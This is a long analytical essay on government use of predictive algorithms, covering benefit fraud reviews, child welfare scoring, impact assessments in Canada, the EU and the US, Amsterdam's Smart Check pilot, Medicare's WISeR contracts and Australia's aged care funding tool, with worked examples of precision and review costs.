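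A good proxy for harm to children is much harder to find. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, the software gives a score from 1 to 20 to help call workers decide whether to investigate. Its first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did. A later version predicted only foster care placement.

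Neither a new report nor a removal is a direct measure of maltreatment. A new report depends on who is watching the family, and a removal depends on caseworkers and judges, so the model partly predicts the behaviour of the county's child welfare system. A child whose suffering nobody notices is recorded as a good outcome. The designers argue that recorded deaths and severe injuries are too rare to train on, and that removal follows an examination of the evidence. They also found that children with the highest scores had more hospital treatment for injuries, which suggests the score picks up some real danger. But that check covers physical injury, and many reports concern neglect, which is easy to confuse with poverty.

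### Predicting what a person will do

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan take the objection further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They examine eight such systems, including the Allegheny tool and the health software, and argue that all of them fail on their own terms.

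Wang and colleagues also raise objections that are not about proxies. An accurate prediction may not help anyone choose what to do. A model might correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date without showing whether to jail the defendant or send a text message reminder. People's lives are also hard to predict. In a 2020 study led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, 160 research teams used years of detailed data on thousands of families to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction, and the best models did only a little better than a simple one with four variables. Forecasts are hard to contest because people cannot prove what they would have done. People also change their behaviour once they learn what raises a score. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is justified before anyone uses it.

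Officials make predictions too. A judge who sets bail is guessing whether the defendant will come back to court, and a call worker who closes a case is guessing that the child is safe. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with a model's rankings. They estimated that following the model could have cut pretrial failures, chiefly missed court dates, by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about two-fifths without more failures. These results come from a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the study is still serious evidence against assuming that human judgement is safer.

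I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model may rank people better than judges do. Wang and colleagues ask whether decisions should be based on people's expected futures at all, which a better ranking does not settle. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the same point using COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and became notorious for wrongly rating Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Even without that gap, people would still debate whether a state may detain someone for a crime they have not committed.

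This is less of a problem in a benefit review, because the model estimates a present fact that an official can check within weeks, and nobody loses money over something they might do next year. Weak proxies and uneven training data are still problems, as is the burden on people whose claims turn out to be correct. We can estimate that burden with simple arithmetic.

### Counting the flags

In an invented example, a benefit has 1,000,000 claims, of which 40,000 contain errors. The base rate, the share of all claims that contain errors, is 4%. A model flags 50,000 claims, and officials find errors in 21% of them. This 21% is the model's precision, and it is the only real figure in the example, taken from UK benefit reviews.

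Officials find 10,500 errors, 26% of the total. If they had picked 50,000 claims at random, they would have found 2,000, so the model does more than five times as well as chance. But nearly four in five of the people it flags, 39,500 in all, have a correct claim and are reviewed unnecessarily.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. This model flags 26% of wrong claims and about 4% of correct ones. If it flagged claims at these rates for a different benefit, where 24% of claims had errors, about two-thirds of its flags would be right. A precision of 21% is therefore respectable only where errors are rare.

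### Where the 21% comes from

Universal Credit is a benefit where errors are common. The 21% figure is for its Targeted Case Reviews, for which DWP was testing a selection model in November 2026. IBTimes UK credits the figure to the Administrative Fairness Lab, based at York Law School. The lab's September 2026 report on the reviews, *Millions Reviewed*, is part of a joint project, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page.

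The number very likely came from the department. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21%, found an incorrect claim. The rate fell from 32% in the first year to 24% and then 20% as the programme grew. These errors include underpayments. In its statistics for 2025-26, DWP separately estimates that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, but the matching figure is a coincidence.

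The 21% also does not measure the new model. According to the National Audit Office, staff reviewed those claims because simple rules or a random draw had selected them. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023 and what proportion officials had upheld. The department's written answer of October 2026, published by UK Parliament, gave neither figure.

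In 2024-25, DWP's reviews found errors in 20% of claims, which is lower than the 24% that specialists found by checking a random sample for the annual statistics. DWP told the auditors that the two exercises are hard to compare because the reviews look for larger errors, whereas the statistics count anything above 10p a week. That is a fair point, and a programme that finds fewer but larger errors could be doing its job.

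DWP has also said that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. If that refers to the share of reviews that find an error, random reviews within the programme would have found errors in 8% to 12% of claims, at most half the rate the specialists found. Reviewers would then be missing or disregarding many errors. DWP could clarify this by publishing the results of its random and targeted reviews side by side, in pounds as well as in cases. The new model should have to beat both random selection and the existing rules, with the same staff and the same definition of an error. Publishing that result would not have to reveal the selection criteria, which DWP wants to keep partly secret.

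### What a needless review costs

Return to the invented benefit, and suppose that correcting an error is worth 1,000 crowns and a review takes 60 crowns of staff time. Let *h* be the harm, in crowns, that a review does to someone whose claim was correct, such as hours spent finding payslips, worry, or late rent. If *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong, the review is worth doing when

1,000*p* > 60 + *h*(1 − *p*), or *p* > (60 + *h*) / (1,000 + *h*).

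Suppose also that errors turn up in 40% of the 10,000 claims with the highest scores, 20% of the next 15,000, 14% of the next 25,000 and 8% of the 50,000 after that. The first 50,000 claims then contain the same 10,500 errors as before. How far down the list the agency should go depends on *h*.

| Harm of a needless review (crowns) | Lowest chance of error worth reviewing | Claims flagged | Errors found | Correct claims reviewed |
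|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 100,000 | 14,500 | 85,500 |
| 50 | 10.5% | 50,000 | 10,500 | 39,500 |
| 150 | 18.3% | 25,000 | 7,000 | 18,000 |
| 300 | 27.7% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The model is the same in every row. The table also shows why average precision is a poor guide to the threshold. At a harm of 150 crowns, the bar is 18.3%. Precision across 50,000 flags is 21%, but the last 25,000 have only a 14% chance of error, which is below the bar.

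We can do a rough version of this sum for the UK. DWP spent about £358 million on its reviews up to March 2025 and credits them with £1,168 million in savings. The difference, divided among the 906,340 reviews that found nothing, is about £890 each. On DWP's figures, the programme as a whole is worth running unless the average needless review does more than £890 of harm. But much of the claimed saving is an estimate of how long overpayments would otherwise have continued, and DWP changed its assumptions in 2023-24 in a way that made each later detection worth more. The savings also come from claimants, including people who made honest mistakes, so they are a gain to the treasury more than to the country.

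### Who should set the value

Rosa's operations manager set the threshold to match the number of staff and never put a value on the harm of a needless review, but every threshold implies one. In the invented example, an agency that could afford any number of reviews and chose to flag 50,000 claims would be valuing that harm at between 22 and 93 crowns per needless review. If staffing limits the number of reviews, whoever sets the staffing budget has largely chosen the threshold.

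A data team can produce the table, but the choice of row belongs to a minister, who answers to Parliament for both the savings and the harm. Ministers have a reason to put a low value on the harm, since the savings appear in their budget and the lost hours do not. They should therefore have to publish the choice in a form that people can argue about, such as a ratio. At 21% precision, the department reviews almost four correct claims for each wrong one, and people can ask a minister to defend that number without knowing anything about machine learning.

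Auditors already accept that checks can reduce fraud and error only so far. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, wrote in July 2026 that getting them below 1% of spending would be unfeasible under the current benefits system, and he is considering a more lenient benchmark for judging DWP's accounts. His reasoning mostly concerns what controls cost the department. Harm to claimants needs separate evidence, and there is little so far. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. Interviews like these can show what kinds of harm occur, but 22 are too few to estimate the average harm.

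Any single figure will also be wrong for many people. Uploading bank statements may take one claimant ten minutes and be nearly impossible for another who is ill or has no computer. Universal Credit claimants have two weeks to send their evidence and risk a suspended payment if they miss the deadline. Agents can, however, send reminders and pause a review when someone is in hospital.

The agency can reduce the harm of a needless review by continuing payments during the review, asking for fewer documents and allowing more time. In the invented example, cutting that harm from 150 crowns to 50 would justify reviewing twice as many claims. Officials would find 3,500 more errors, and the total harm to people with correct claims would fall from 2.7 million crowns to just under 2 million.

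## Deciding whether to go ahead: assessments, pilots and stopping rules

Before using the model on this year's claims, Rosa's agency needs more than good results on last year's. It has to find out whether the law allows the model, whether the model beats what staff do now, and whether its mistakes fall mainly on one kind of claimant. It also has to decide what result would make it abandon the model. These questions are easiest to answer before launch, when no family's rent depends on the software and no minister has announced it.

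### What to settle before the first live case

An agency needs legal authority both for the decision and for the data behind it. A housing statute may let officials review any claim, while tax law bars the tax authority from giving them payroll records to do so. Canadian federal departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before they build or buy anything, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to a questionnaire described below. The agency should attach the lawyers' signed opinion to the proposal so that ministers see any doubts, which they did not in the case of Robodebt.

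The agency then needs to compare the model fairly with present practice, which means measuring how well staff choose claims now. The agency may never have measured this before. A model can easily do better than random selection and still do worse than an experienced clerk using two rules of thumb.

Error rates by group come next. The two that matter most are the share of correct claims that the model flags and the share of wrong claims that it misses. Calculating them by ethnic origin or disability requires data that European data protection law tightly restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, eased these restrictions in July 2026. Agencies that use AI may now process such data to look for bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They must disguise people's identities, not share the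 data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation does not require agencies to look for bias.

### Running the model in shadow

In shadow running, the software scores live cases while officials decide as before, without seeing the scores, so the scores don't affect anyone's payment. Afterwards the agency compares the decisions the scores would have led to with the ones officials made.

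A shadow month readily exposes obvious faults, such as a payroll feed that arrives late or a model that flags 5,000 claims when the tests predicted 2,000. It would probably have exposed HMRC's accidental five-year travel match before any payments stopped.

Precision is harder to estimate, because officials learn whether a claim contains an error only if they review it. Suppose that in one shadow month the staff of Rosa's agency choose 2,000 claims in the usual way and find errors in 240 of them, or 12%. The model also selects 2,000 claims, 500 of which staff chose too. Those 500 contain 150 errors, or 30%, but this rate is probably too high for the model's selections as a whole, because claims that staff also found suspicious are more likely to contain errors. Nobody has reviewed the model's other 1,500. If reviewers check a random 300 of them and find 45 errors, the whole 1,500 probably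 contain about 225. The model's precision is then about 375 out of 2,000, or 19%, which is still better than the staff's 12% but much lower than 30%.

Comparing groups takes far more cases. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 800 claims as correct, 600 from citizens and 200 from foreign nationals, and the model would have flagged 10% of the citizens' claims and 15% of the foreign nationals'. With so few claims, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point in the foreign nationals' favour to ten and a half points against them. Narrowing that range to two points either side of the estimate would take about 6,000 confirmed claims. To get them, the agency would have to review about 6,600 claims drawn at random, which would take all its reviewers more than three months and put most of the families through a needless review.

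Shadow running cannot show how Tomas will behave with 0.74 on his screen, or how claimants will react to a letter. Finding out requires a small live pilot, preferably one in which payments continue during a review. The pilot should use the people who will do the job later, which HMRC's did not.

### Deciding in advance what would end the project

A stopping rule is a written commitment, made before the results are known, to end a project if they fall below a stated threshold. It is useful because a team that has spent two years on a model will tend to interpret a middling result favourably.

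Rosa's agency might set a rule that the project ends unless the model's precision is at least five points above the staff's. The project also ends if the agency cannot rule out, from the evidence, a gap of more than four points between groups in how often the model flags correct claims. A named official who had no part in building the model applies the rule on a fixed date, and the supplier's contract lets the agency leave on that date without a penalty.

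The model in the example passes the precision test, with 19% against 12%. It fails the group test because, with only 800 confirmed claims, the gap between groups might be as large as ten points. If the agency instead wrote the group test so that the project ended only when the evidence proved a gap, a small enough pilot would always pass, because it would have too few claims to prove one.

A fair objection to putting the burden of proof on the model is that staff may treat groups unequally too. An agency that tests only the software could reject a model that treats groups more equally than its staff do. The agency can address this by running the same test on staff decisions and publishing both results, though this makes the exercise even larger.

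### Canada's points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the final results, before they put an automated decision system into production. The directive also covers software that only supports an official. The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels.

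| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may make it | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may make it | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | An official | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | An official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

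Level II also requires a plain-language notice to the public, an analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics, and an individual explanation whenever the department refuses a benefit. The deduction for safeguards can move a system to a lower level and so change which requirements apply. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 48%, which is Level II, and the department no longer needs an official to make the final decision.

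Published assessments show how many points each answer earns. The scores below use version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, an older one that two departments filled in. Suppose Rosa's agency were Canadian and built a first model from its own claim and payment records, without the unreliable tax data. Two conscientious officials could fill in the form as follows.

| Question | First official | Points | Second official | Points |
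|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | No | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| Particularly vulnerable clients? | No | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| Assessments that need judgement or discretion? | No | 0 | Yes | 4 |
| Can the agency undo the effects? | Yes | 1 | Probably | 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Little or none | 1 | Moderate | 2 |
| Effect on health and well-being | Little or none | 1 | Moderate | 2 |
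| Effect on economic interests | Little or none | 1 | Moderate | 2 |
| Sensitivity of the data | Lower grade | 1 | Higher grade | 3 |
| Thirteen other scoring questions, answered alike | | 25 | | 25 |
| **Total** | | **30** | | **46** |

In that version, 30 points meant Level I and 46 meant Level II. The software, data and claimants are the same in both columns, but only the second official's answers lead to an outside expert and a public notice.

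The first column is close to what one department did. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that sorts a backlog of unemployment benefit recalculations so that the department can close those unlikely to change anyone's payment. The model scored 30. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, and it consulted nobody outside the federal government. It was frank about the worst case, in which a person is due more money but the model marks the recalculation as making no difference. Officers redo the calculation if the person asks, but Level I requires no notice, so few people would know to ask. The department also pasted a paragraph about reducing the backlog into both of the boxes meant for explaining why the effects on rights and on dignity would be small.

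Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover an AI assistant that looks up rules for clerks who correct civil servants' pay. At that stage the department had run it only on synthetic data. Its team answered yes to the questions on scrutiny, vulnerability and discretion and scored 54, which the 15% deduction lowered to 46, or Level II. The prototype was therefore rated riskier than a working model that closes files on unemployed people, mostly because the pay team answered more candidly.

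The scoring has also changed between versions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a very similar benefit-recalculation project put it at Level II with only 27 points, presumably because the maximum was lower at the time. The current guide tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer.

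Outside review could catch such answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the questionnaire first and go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy. But review is required only from Level II, so nobody outside the department has to check a doubtful Level I rating. Reviewers also cannot stop a project, because the department may reject their advice, though the guide suggests that it give its reasons.

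Even so, Canada's system has the great merit that anyone can read the forms, see how many points each answer earned and dispute the scoring.

### The European and American assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the "high-risk" systems that the Act lists by purpose rather than by points score. The list includes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits. An agency like Rosa's, whose model only selects claims for review, might argue that the model doesn't assess eligibility, but that argument looks weak when a flag stops the payment.

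*Article 27*, as published online by the European Commission, sets out what the assessment contains. The agency describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It identifies who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It also describes its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the result to the national authority that supervises AI products, but does not have to wait for approval.

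The list does not include whether the system is necessary. That question belongs to the older data protection impact assessment, in which an agency must judge whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. If a high risk remains after the agency's safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the processing. This is a stronger external check than anything in Article 27. Since the 2026 amendments, an agency may cross-refer from one assessment to the other, and the EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. These changes will save work, but they will also make it easy to complete both assessments without much thought.

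Of the three, only the American rules for federal agencies include an explicit order to stop. In memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget defined AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before use, a written impact assessment reviewed by someone not involved in the development, continuing monitoring, oversight by trained people and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

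Under the memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small, time-limited pilots can be exempt. The memorandum also sets no maximum error rate, so an agency can follow every required practice and still launch a poor model. It does not bind the states, so it does not cover Michigan's food-aid tool.

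### When the European duties begin

The high-risk rules, including Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, including those for benefits, policing and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

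Existing systems have longer to comply. If an agency starts using a system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties generally apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's welfare model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Act's separate deadline of 31 December 2030, which some accounts give for these systems, applies to components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and asylum fingerprints.

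The European Union explains in the preamble to the amendments that the grace period applies to the type of system rather than to each copy. If a supplier sold the first copy of a product in November 2027, an agency could apparently install the same design in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Agencies that want to postpone the paperwork therefore have a reason to buy old designs and leave them unchanged, even when a fix would be sensible.

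### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what these laws will require. The city's enforcement staff look further into applications for social assistance that may be inaccurate or unlawful. From about 2020, a team of investigators and data scientists developed an algorithm called Smart Check to help decide which applications to investigate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the team wanted to find more unlawful applications with fewer false alarms, reduce bias compared with the existing method, and show why each application was flagged.

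The Dutch government's algorithm register describes a model that learned from historical data and used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the result. According to a press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism nonprofit, the data points included previous benefit applications, the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others, so that the model would stop learning the pattern.

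At the end of 2021 the team presented the project to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Its members considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. They also objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. The team removed potentially discriminatory variables, took more care to justify its use of data, and carried on.

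The pilot on live applications ran from April 2023 into the summer. The city's platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists report that the model was no better than caseworkers at picking applications worth investigating, and that its errors had changed direction, so that Dutch nationals and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The two accounts conflict on performance, and the city has more reason to be generous. Neither account suggests that the pilot established equal treatment.

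In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences whom the team had asked to follow the project, advised the city to end it. He argued that some risk of automating unequal treatment was inevitable and that the city had not shown enough need for the tool to justify that risk. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped development that month because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

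One reading is that careful practice worked, and that the project was handled impressively compared with Robodebt. The team consulted early enough to change the model, tested it on a limited scale, looked for bias and published what it was doing. When the evidence fell short, an elected politician ended the project after a few months of live use.

On the other reading, the premise was wrong and the careful practice mostly delayed the city in admitting it. The Participation Council asked the city to stop 20 months before the alderman decided. The team treated the council's advice largely as a list of variables to remove, but removing variables could not answer the objection that the whole search was out of proportion.

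The first reading is right about the harm avoided, but it depends on a condition that no model could have met. No pilot can make anyone certain that a system does not discriminate, and the arithmetic above suggests that a few months of applications could not settle the question even roughly. The city could have known this before starting. The same condition would have ruled out the caseworkers' own selection, which the project was meant to improve on and which continued after it ended.

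The second reading is therefore stronger on the main point, although this does not prove that every such model is a mistake. Even if the bias analysis had found no bias, Amsterdam would still have had to decide whether catching a small percentage of irregular applications justified searching the records of everyone who applied. It could have decided that in March 2022, based on the number of irregular applications, the sums involved and the data the search required.

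## Who holds the decision: lawmakers, agency, supplier, software and official

In Amsterdam an alderman ended the Smart Check pilot, and anyone who disagreed knew whom to write to. It is often much harder to tell who holds a government decision. The official who signs it may have no power over the software, and the people who built the software may never see a case. One way to find out is to trace a single wrong result along the decision chain and ask at each link who could have changed it, whether they knew enough to do so, and whom they answer to. Rosa's agency stopped her housing allowance because late payroll data made her income seem to jump. A map of that decision would look like this.

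| Link | Power over the result | Knowledge | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister and legislature | Can change the law or the savings target for everyone | Know the overpayment total, but not the fault in the payroll data | Voters |
| Policy team | Can keep payments running during reviews | Knows how many payments stop, but perhaps not what happens to the families | The minister |
| Data team or supplier | Can retrain or withdraw the model | Knows how the score works, but never sees Rosa's file | The agency, perhaps only through a contract |
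| Operations manager | Can raise the threshold | Knows how many reviews staff can do | The head of the agency |
| Tomas | Can restore Rosa's allowance today | Knows what his screen and Rosa tell him | His supervisor |
| Tribunal | Can restore it months later | Sees the payslips, but probably not the model | Higher courts |

Tomas is the only person who can help Rosa this week, and he may not know that her bakery files its payroll late. The data team could fix the payroll fault for thousands of people, but only if someone like Tomas reports it.

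An agency should fill in such a table from documents. The legal delegation names the officials who may sign a decision. The supplier's contract sets out whether the agency can inspect the model and what a change costs. If the supplier charges for each new threshold and takes six months to install it, the operations manager has formal power to change thresholds but can rarely use it. The agency should also check the software's screens, because an official can hardly choose an option that they do not offer.

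### From the front desk to the design team

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make policy through the discretion they use with each person they meet. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers reduced that discretion at Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials there had once judged each case. Later they filled in forms on a screen that limited their choices, and eventually the system made nearly all routine decisions by itself.

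Bovens and Zouridis argued that the discretion had moved to the people who turn the law into software. A statute might say that a student "lives away from home", and someone has to decide what the computer will accept as proof. That choice applies to every student, and no legislature votes on it. They saw real benefits too, since software removes the influence of an official's moods and favours. But they worried that courts and parliaments, after a century of learning to supervise officials, had hardly begun to supervise designers.

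In Australia, job seekers must complete set activities to keep their payments. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut someone off for missing these activities, but nobody updated the payment system to match, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. Its report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, found that from April 2022 to July 2024 the system automatically and unlawfully cancelled payments without the oversight the law required.

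So the software kept applying the old law for more than two years after Parliament changed it, although no designer had set out to use any new discretion. A map of authority should therefore name someone whose job is to check the software whenever the law changes.

### Rules that software sets

Designers sometimes change the rules on purpose. In the United States, disability examiners make the first decision on disability claims to the Social Security Administration, and they must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, from whether the claimant is working to whether the claimant could do any job. Examiners answer questions on each screen, and the program assembles a standard explanation of the decision. If the claimant appeals, administrative judges and later the federal courts read that explanation.

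Eli Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that the software an examiner uses can limit what a court sees. If the screens leave no room for a lawful line of reasoning, that reasoning will not appear in the explanation. A judge will have no reason to ask why it is missing, and will assume that the examiner considered the point and found nothing in it.

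Talbert's main example is a change to eCAT in version 9.0. At the last of the five steps, examiners use tables that combine a claimant's physical capacity with age, education and work experience. Rule 204.00 in those tables covers people who can still do heavy work, and it points to a refusal. The agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could not inadvertently treat that rule as settling a claim. It announced the change to staff in an administrative message and did not amend the regulation.

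The agency describes eCAT as a way to document an examiner's analysis and make sure the examiner considers all the relevant policies. In this example, it has a good defence for blocking an automatic refusal. The tables measure physical strength, so a claimant with severe depression might be able to lift heavy boxes and still be unable to hold a job. The block probably protected such people. But a few lines of configuration could just as easily have blocked an approval, and claimants would have had no better chance to comment on it.

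Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains migrants, has risk assessment software that used to recommend either detention or release. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. Talbert cites a study estimating that releases fell by half.

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it can bind anyone, but the law exempts rules about internal procedure. Talbert would require that process for software only when officials must use it in decisions on benefits or liberty, it closes off legally permissible reasoning across many cases, and it also produces the official record. That test seems about right, though it depends on someone outside the agency finding out that a screen has changed.

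### Paying a contractor from what it saves

A contract can influence results without changing any rule or code. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatment without requiring prior approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to review approval requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, some nerve stimulators and a knee operation for arthritis. Doctors who do not request approval in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

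The companies earn a percentage of the spending they prevent. Suppose that a company handles 10,000 requests a year for treatments that cost $5,000 on average, and keeps 15% of the savings. If it refuses 10% of requests, it saves Medicare $5 million and earns $750,000. If it refuses 12%, it earns $900,000. The refusal rate could rise without anyone at the company refusing a request dishonestly, because the company decides how confident the software must be to approve a request without further checks, and how many minutes a clinician has for each doubtful file.

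The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, answered this concern when it announced the pilot in June 2025. Licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse. Medicare's coverage rules stay the same. The agency also adjusts each company's payment based on the quality and speed of its work and the experience of doctors and patients.

The promise about clinicians addresses the risk of a machine acting alone, but the clinicians work for the company that gains from refusals. The quality adjustment targets that gain, and whether it works depends on its size. In the invented example, a company that refuses more and loses 10% of its fee for poor quality still earns $810,000, which is $60,000 more than before. The penalty would have to reach about 17% of the fee to remove the gain.

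Medicare has a serious spending problem. Doctors usually earn more when they do more, and the programme's spending on skin substitutes rose from roughly $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare could reasonably want a reviewer with no stake in spending, but it could have had one by paying a flat fee for each review, regardless of the decision.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

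Support at Home is an Australian programme that pays for nursing, cleaning and other help so that older people can stay out of residential care. It began on 1 November 2025 and has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

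An assessor interviews the older person, by telephone in about a quarter of cases, and records the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form includes 11 clinical tests, such as those for memory and mobility, which the assessor uses as needed. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the person's priority for receiving it. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the result.

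The funding algorithm has three layers: what the person can do, how well existing help meets the person's needs, and "compounding factors" that make one case more complicated than others like it. The government set out the first two layers in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third consists of regression equations, which are statistical formulas fitted to past data, and the Rules do not contain them, according to an internal email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The people who drafted the Rules and the people who fitted the equations now share the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis wrote about.

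The private consultancies KPMG and PwC helped design the tool, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site. *Aged care single assessment system*, by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), records that the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out the assessments.

#### The trial and the advice

Designers began prototyping in 2020. In a 2022 trial, assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month live trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

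Taylor Fry noticed that assessors had hardly used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial. The department had also noticed this and reminded them to use the tests. The firm advised that a system meant for setting funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding. It mainly assessed a system that would work alongside human funding decisions in 2024-25. Its brief did not cover whether the system would be good enough to work without a human decision-maker.

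Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, and the department used them to adjust the classification algorithm. But this was not a shadow trial, which would have run the final algorithm under the final law and compared its results with what assessors would have decided. The department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout, a Senate hearing heard, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

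#### The October instruction

Under early guidance, assessors would have had an override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, senators heard that the government decided to remove it in the run-up to the 2024-25 budget. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department published a new edition of the assessment manual, which allows overrides only to recommend short-term support or residential care. Assessors must not use one to change a person's ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4.

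The override button stayed in the software. If an assessor used it, the system prompted them for a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessor's employer. If assessors asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the result right, the department's staff briefing notes gave the answer that it used data from over 22,000 assessments. Those assessments recorded what assessors saw and recommended, but they could not show whether a given level of funding kept people safe at home. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had studied this.

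The department also told assessors that it had no choice, because the Rules allow no classification other than the algorithm's. That was accurate, but the government had written the Rules a few months earlier.

When senators asked in 2026 what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, said that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said, and to confirm that it accurately represents the person. The algorithm does not use the notes that assessors type into free-text boxes, though these notes help assessors write the support plan.

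#### The case for consistency

The government removed the override to make results more consistent. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs got vastly different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20% to 25% of approved packages were at the top level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. He said some people received more than they needed, and unspent package funds had reached A$4 billion.

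Overpaying one person also leaves less for others when the budget is limited. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story. If assessors could override freely, bolder assessors' clients would move ahead of cautious assessors' clients.

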